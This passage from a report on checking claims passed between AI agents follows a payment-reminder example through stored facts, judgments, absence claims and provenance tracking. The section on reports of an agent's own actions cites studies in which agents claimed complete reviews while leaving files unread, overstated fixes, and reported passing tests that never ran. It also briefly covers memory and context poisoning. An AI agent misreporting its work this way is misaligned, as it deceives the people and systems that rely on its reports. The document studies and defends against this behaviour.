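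Write access needs similar care, because someone who deliberately enters a false claim can mislead every agent that trusts the store, perhaps long after the change. Separate accounts, limited write permissions and a record of every change make false entries harder to introduce and easier to trace, but they cannot prevent a person with legitimate access from making one.

### Guidance from AWS and OWASP

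Industry guidance covers many of the same risks, though it doesn't always distinguish an authoritative store from shared agent memory. AWS recommends testing an agent's output against reference material before saving it, with a second model as judge when an error could be serious. The benchmark partly supports using a judge, which refused 68% of false claims on Llama but none on Qwen. Testing against reference material should catch a value that the research agent invented, but it would miss one that the agent copied correctly from a false or expired document.

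AWS also advises storing a confidence score with each entry, but warns against relying on the score the writing model gives itself. This fits the evidence from MemTX, where a threshold based on the writer's confidence made no difference to safety.

AWS's advice on recovery is broader than MemTX's rollback. When a check finds that an agent made a false claim, AWS recommends marking every memory entry the agent wrote in that session for another check and alerting the other agents. This could catch an undeclared copy if it came from the same session, but it would also mean rechecking many sound entries. AWS's memory service marks outdated entries as invalid instead of deleting them, which preserves the history an investigator would need.

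AWS recommends updating a knowledge base automatically when its source documents change and flagging content that has become too old. Automatic updates are probably more useful for contracts, because a two-year-old payment term may still be correct while one saved yesterday may already be out of date. Nakayashiki's result also suggests that software should act when a source changes, since agents made little use of dates alone.

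AWS's advice for failed look-ups fits independent grounding less well. AWS recommends letting the agent continue with its model's general knowledge as long as it states the uncertainty. That knowledge doesn't include Norvale's payment term, so the payments agent should wait or ask a person.

OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, treats these problems mainly as security risks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists "Memory & Context Poisoning" and "Cascading Failures" as separate entries. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains that the first also covers material that agents retrieve, so it includes corrupted document collections as well as corrupted agent memory. The second covers errors that spread from one agent to others.

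In the benchmark, agents received false documents without any attacker breaking into the memory, and the answering agent repeated uncontested false claims almost every time. Controls that only keep intruders out of the memory would not have prevented this.

The list draws on past security incidents and, according to OWASP (2025), on input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers. That makes it a useful guide to what can go wrong, but it doesn't measure how well any safeguard works. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* describes one of the list's principles, "least agency", as giving an agent only the autonomy its task requires. Under this principle, the payments agent would be able to read the few fields it needs in the contract register but not change them.

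## Claims the store cannot settle

The register can stop a reminder based on the wrong payment term because it has a field for payment terms. But agents pass on many claims that no field records. The table gives an example of each main kind from the Norvale case and the best available way to handle it.

| Kind of claim | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Derived number | "Payment is ten days late" | Recompute it from the stored payment term and dates |
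| Inference or judgment | "Norvale is short of cash" | Check the facts behind it and keep the conclusion marked as unverified |
| Absence | "Norvale's contract has no late-fee clause" | Repeat the search and report what it covered |
| Report of the agent's own action | "I have sent Norvale the reminder" | Inspect the mail system |
| New finding | "Norvale pays only on the last Friday of the month" | Repeat the analysis, then test it on new payments |

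Most of the evidence on these treatments comes from setups in which software or a separate model checked one agent's finished work. None of the studies tested a pipeline in which each receiving agent repeats the check itself.

### The cost of admitting only stored facts

A pipeline that rejects every claim the store does not support can discard useful findings. Suppose the company asks the research agent why Norvale's payments arrive late. The agent notices that the last four all arrived on the last Friday of a month and concludes that Norvale pays only on those days. The register has no field for payment habits, so the pipeline would reject this conclusion, even though the company uses the agent to find such explanations.

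Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, prove that any strict rule relying only on an incomplete store must sometimes accept a false claim or reject a true one. Suppose two companies have identical records of Norvale paying on last Fridays. At one, Norvale has a standing policy of paying on those days. At the other, a temporary clerk who has since left Norvale happened to choose them. A rule that uses only the records must give the same verdict on whether Norvale has such a policy, so it will be wrong about one of the companies. Better search cannot help, because the records do not contain the difference.

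Besides supported, contradicted and unsupported claims, the paper describes claims that are *out of schema*, which the store has no way to express. A second search of the register may find a missing payment term, but no query will return a payment habit.

Instead of a strict rule, Li and Song propose giving unsupported claims less weight. If a model first assigns an explanation *x* the probability *p*(*x*), and *E*(*x*) measures how poorly the evidence fits it, the new weight is

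*p*<sub>λ</sub>(*x*) = *p*(*x*) e<sup>−λ*E*(*x*)</sup> / *Z*,

where λ sets how much the evidence counts and *Z* makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose the agent gives the last-Friday policy a probability of 0.7 and a wrongly addressed invoice 0.3, and the records support only the wrong address. With λ = 1, *E* = 1 for the policy and *E* = 0 for the address, the policy's weight falls to about 0.46. As λ grows without limit, it falls to 0, which is the strict rule again.

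Li and Song also want contradicted claims to lose more weight than unsupported ones, and missing support to count more against a claim when the store is nearly complete. Their work is theoretical, and few designers will have good values for *E* or λ. But a pipeline can apply the same idea without them by keeping an unsupported claim, marking it as unverified and looking for evidence elsewhere.

### Recomputing derived numbers

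Derived numbers are the easiest of these claims to check, and ordinary code should do the arithmetic. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a system that does this for scientific papers. Models extract the numbers and record where each one appears, then fixed Python functions run eleven kinds of check, such as adding up a table row and comparing the sum with the printed total.

The inputs must come from the store, not the message. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) shows that models readily calculate from unsupported premises. A model asked how many settlements the Normans controlled answers that the passage does not say, but if the question states that they controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants each and asks for the total, it computes 4,800. "30 days" is the same kind of premise, a number the model can calculate with. On school mathematics problems,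 models flagged an unsupported premise 8 to 30 percentage points less often when they could calculate with it. A prompt meant to prevent this lowered accuracy by 22 points and did not improve detection. The largest of the four models tested had only 26 billion parameters, so stronger models may be more careful.

A small percentage error can pass a tolerance check and then become a large one after subtraction. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) counts a recomputed result as reproduced if it is within 5% of the published one, unless the target sets another tolerance. Under the 5% rule, a payment term of 47 days instead of 45 would pass, at 4.4% off. But on 10 April, it would leave Norvale seven days to pay instead of five, a 40% error. The pipeline should therefore fetch the exact inputs and use the recomputed result.

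Finding the same number somewhere in the records is weaker evidence than recomputing it. If an agent reports that Norvale pays 12.4 days late on average, a search may find 12.4 next to another customer's name. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which studies papers written by AI research agents, describes a checker that certifies a number only if the text around the matching entry identifies the claimed quantity better than chance. The checker also ignores the agents' own prose and notes, because a number's appearance there is not evidence that an experiment produced it.

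Recomputation cannot correct a bad input. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that all 24 recomputations of its headline results from raw data matched, but warns that they would also match if a response were mislabelled.

### Judgments that become facts

An agent might see two late payments and a request for longer terms and infer that Norvale is short of cash. The payments agent can confirm all three facts without confirming the conclusion, because a slow approval process would explain the facts equally well.

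*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how such a conclusion gains authority at a handoff. The first agent may be considering several explanations, but it has to pass on a single answer, which the next agent treats as settled. Structured fields hide doubt especially well, because "Credit risk: high" looks the same whether it comes from audited accounts or a guess.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a coding agent investigated why an application played no sound. The agent delegated an assessment, which suggested that one audio component might not be receiving a signal. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that the component carried no audio and caused the silence. A later repair succeeded, but it bypassed several components at once, so it did not show which one was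 at fault.

The research agent should therefore send a judgment with the facts behind it and any other explanation it considered. The payments agent could then mention possible cash trouble in a note to the account manager, but should not cut Norvale's credit because of it.

### Claims that something does not exist

A search of a contract may return no late-fee clause because the contract has none or because the search missed it. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for telling these cases apart. Let *S*(*q*) be everything the question asks about and *S*(*E*) everything the evidence is meant to cover. If the evidence contains no match, the answer "no" is justified only when the evidence covers *S*(*E*) completely and *S*(*q*) ⊆ *S*(*E*); otherwise the answer is "unknown".

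In their example, the question is whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. If an agent has a list of titles and none contains the phrase, the answer is no only if the list is the conference's complete index. If the list is the top 20 search results, or a complete index of only the main track, the answer is unknown. Similarly, an agent that has read all of contract C-204 cannot rule out a late-fee clause in a later amendment.

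Min and colleagues tested this with 2,500 pairs of examples, each pair having the same question and listed facts but different coverage. Models from three families often recognised complete evidence but also tended to treat partial evidence as complete. Changing the prompt mostly replaced unjustified "no" answers with unnecessary "unknown" ones.

A model can treat a missing value as false even when the source clearly marks it as missing. In an experiment described in *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a table marked one field as not supplied. The instructions said this meant unknown rather than false, and they allowed a call that would have supplied the value. In one recorded run, a Qwen model reasoned that it could not confirm the field, ruled out the candidate and answered without making the call.

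Fact-checking tools differ in how they treat absence. The checking instructions in *LLMpedia* (2026) require the verdict "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence doesn't address a claim. That suits an open-ended search but would be too cautious for a contract that an agent has read in full. The instructions in *RankJudge* (2026) mostly exclude claims that something is absent, so a pipeline that borrowed them could relay the claim that a contract has "no late-fee clause" without checking it.

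The receiving agent needs to know the scope of the search. If the report is only "No late-fee clause found", the payments agent can't tell what to repeat or whether the search left anything out. A report with enough detail would be "No late-fee clause in C-204 or its two amendments, read in full on 10 April".

### Reports of an agent's own actions

Agents often misreport their own work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, then compared their reports with records of what they had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The test was lenient because it counted a file as read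 if the agent had read a single line, but the researchers had designed the tasks to demand thorough reading.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. In a separate experiment with six models, requiring the main agent to delegate work to subagents made reviews more complete. But when a review was still incomplete, the report hid the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

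Yang and colleagues found similar problems in reports from everyday programming. Of the 435 reports they examined, 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after making real changes and passing real tests.

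An agent's tool log can expose some false reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an agent that reported "All tests pass" when its log contained only file reads and text searches. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra and their list of common errors to compare each claim in a report with the log. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. Given only a one-sentence request, the same model found 59.7%, and 78.8% of its alarms were correct.

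A log records what an agent did but not always the result, so the receiver also has to inspect the right part of the system itself. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was for an older version of the program, and the new version had not started.

The result of a check can also depend on when it is made. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a test in which an outside process kept breaking a database about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported success after a test write that happened to work before the fault returned. Checks on the database itself caught all 11 false reports. For the reminder to Norvale, software should look in the mail system for a message with the right address and invoice number, then look again later in case the message has bounced.

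### New findings

A claim that Norvale pays only on the last Friday of the month needs several kinds of check. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes recomputation, reproduction and replication. Recomputation means running the research agent's script again on the same payments, which would catch a copying error. Reproduction means having another agent write its own analysis, which might reveal that the script confused the date of payment with the date of entry. Replication requires new data, here Norvale's next few payments. Only replication could distinguish a lasting policy from a former clerk's habit.

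Agents can make the early checks easier by linking each claim to its evidence as they write. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes a research system that attaches a line of the experiment log to every sentence containing a number. Software then checks that the number in the sentence agrees with the one in the log to within 5%. Of 639 numerical claims in 15 papers, 627 passed, and at most four of the 12 failures were real mismatches. The check confirms that the system reported its results accurately, but it doesn't test whether the experiments were sound.

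A pipeline can use a finding that has not yet passed a suitable check, as long as the resulting work is easy to undo. For example, the payments agent might schedule its next reminder for the day after the last Friday of the month, but it should not change Norvale's due date.

### Carrying "unverified" through five agents

An "unverified" mark is useful only if agents keep it when they pass the claim on. Cao and Dou tested this with claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia. They chose claims that the dataset labels as having too little evidence to support or contradict them. Each claim passed through five agents three times, with a different random seed each time. Some runs used the same model at all five stages, while others used five different models in a fixed order: Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite.

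In the plain version, agents passed on ordinary text. In the provenance version, each agent also received the claim's support status, source, evidence and transmission history, and returned all of these in a structured format. The researchers then tested whether each output entailed the original claim and whether the original entailed the output. They called an output *equivalent* if each entailed the other, *expanded* if it entailed the original but added something, and *contracted* if it kept only part of the original.

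The table shows the results after the fifth agent. The one-model columns combine separate runs of all five models.

| Compared with the original claim | One model, plain text | One model, provenance | Five models, plain text | Five models, provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Expanded | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Contracted | 3.87% | 0.04% | 6.73% | 0.13% |
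| Contradicted | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Drifted or lost | 7.43% | 0.95% | 12.33% | 1.40% |

The decline in plain text was uneven. In the one-model runs, equivalence fell to 74.73% after the first agent, and the other four together removed only another 12 points. With five models, 79.27% of the claims were still equivalent after three agents, but only 41.60% after the fourth, which was always Mistral. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the model from that of its position, nor does it show that mixing models is harmful in general.

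The claims changed very little when they carried provenance. But an unsupported claim can score high without being true, because the score measures only how intact the claim is when it reaches the end. Preserving the "unverified" mark helps only if the last agent treats the claim with caution, and the experiment did not test how agents used the claims.

The structured format may account for part of the effect. The plain-text agents wrote a fresh summary each time, while the others had a field for the claim, which makes copying easier. Cao and Dou did not test the components separately. Testing the same format without status or evidence would show how much the provenance contributed.

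The provenance did not always survive either. Mistral kept all of it in only 64.60% of its outputs. Granite then scored 99.93%, but this measured only how well it preserved what it received, not whether the record had survived from the beginning. The score also does not show which part was lost. Losing the transmission history might not matter much, but losing the word "unverified" would make a guess look like a fact.

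Software can avoid this by keeping the record outside the message and attaching it at every handoff. Wang and colleagues distinguish links that the system records while it runs, links inferred afterwards, and links that an agent declares itself, which they consider the weakest. Even a reliable record of where a claim came from does not show that an agent transformed the source correctly. An agent may truthfully list the register as the source for "ten days late" and still have made an arithmetic error.

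### Recovering evidence when doubt arises

Provenance can also lead an agent back to evidence no longer in its context. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (Zheng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that stores conclusions and evidence separately. The agent's context contains a short summary of facts, hypotheses and unfinished work, while an archive stores every action and its result. Entries in the summary cite their supporting archive records by number.

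Suppose an agent inspects a program at step 6, decides that one setting causes a fault, changes it and marks the work as finished. The original inspection can then leave the context. If a test fails at step 24, software detects this and restores the step-6 record, so the agent can reconsider what it saw instead of relying on its earlier conclusion. The agent can also restore the record itself by reopening the finished work.

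Zheng and colleagues tested the system on 150 software repair tasks, running each version three times. The versions in the table differ only in how they choose old evidence.

| Old evidence that returns to the context | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| The most recent records | 80.89% | 169,200 |
| Records that match a keyword search | 83.33% | 182,700 |
| Records linked to current conclusions and unfinished work | 80.00% | 209,800 |
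| The same, plus records behind finished work when doubt arises | 86.89% | 208,600 |

The version with links alone did no better than keeping the latest records. The gain came from reopening finished work. In each run, the full system solved 14 or 15 tasks that the version without reopening failed, and failed four that the version without reopening solved. The evidence the full system recovered was 18 steps old on average, so a short window of recent history would usually have missed it. An agent that kept its entire history in context solved only 68% of the tasks and used about 1.7 million tokens per task.

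These tests concern one agent that passes work to itself from step to step, not separate agents. The software checks that a cited record exists and is of a suitable type, but not whether it supports the conclusion. An archive preserves what the agent saw at the time, so only a new query can show whether somebody has amended the register since.

### When to pass provenance and when to look again

Passing along a claim's provenance is enough when the next agent only has to repeat the claim with the right degree of doubt. For example, a writing agent can put "possible cash trouble, unverified" into an internal note without investigating Norvale's finances. Provenance may also be enough when software recorded the source, the source cannot have changed (as with a fixed snapshot), and the agent does not need to interpret the source.

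A fresh look-up is necessary when the store holds the fact and the agent is about to act on it in a way that is hard to undo. It is also necessary if the fact may have changed, the sender wrote its own citation, or a new observation conflicts with the claim. Provenance still helps the agent know what to fetch in these cases. For example, the message "five days late, from term C-204, invoice dated 1 March, calculated on 20 April" gives the payments agent everything it needs to query the term and repeat the calculation.

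Some decisions depend on a claim that neither careful provenance nor another query to the register can settle. For example, the company may be considering whether to stop supplying Norvale because Norvale seems short of cash. Provenance would keep the doubt on record, and the register would return the same payment term. The agents should gather what evidence they can, such as Norvale's published accounts, and leave the decision to a person.
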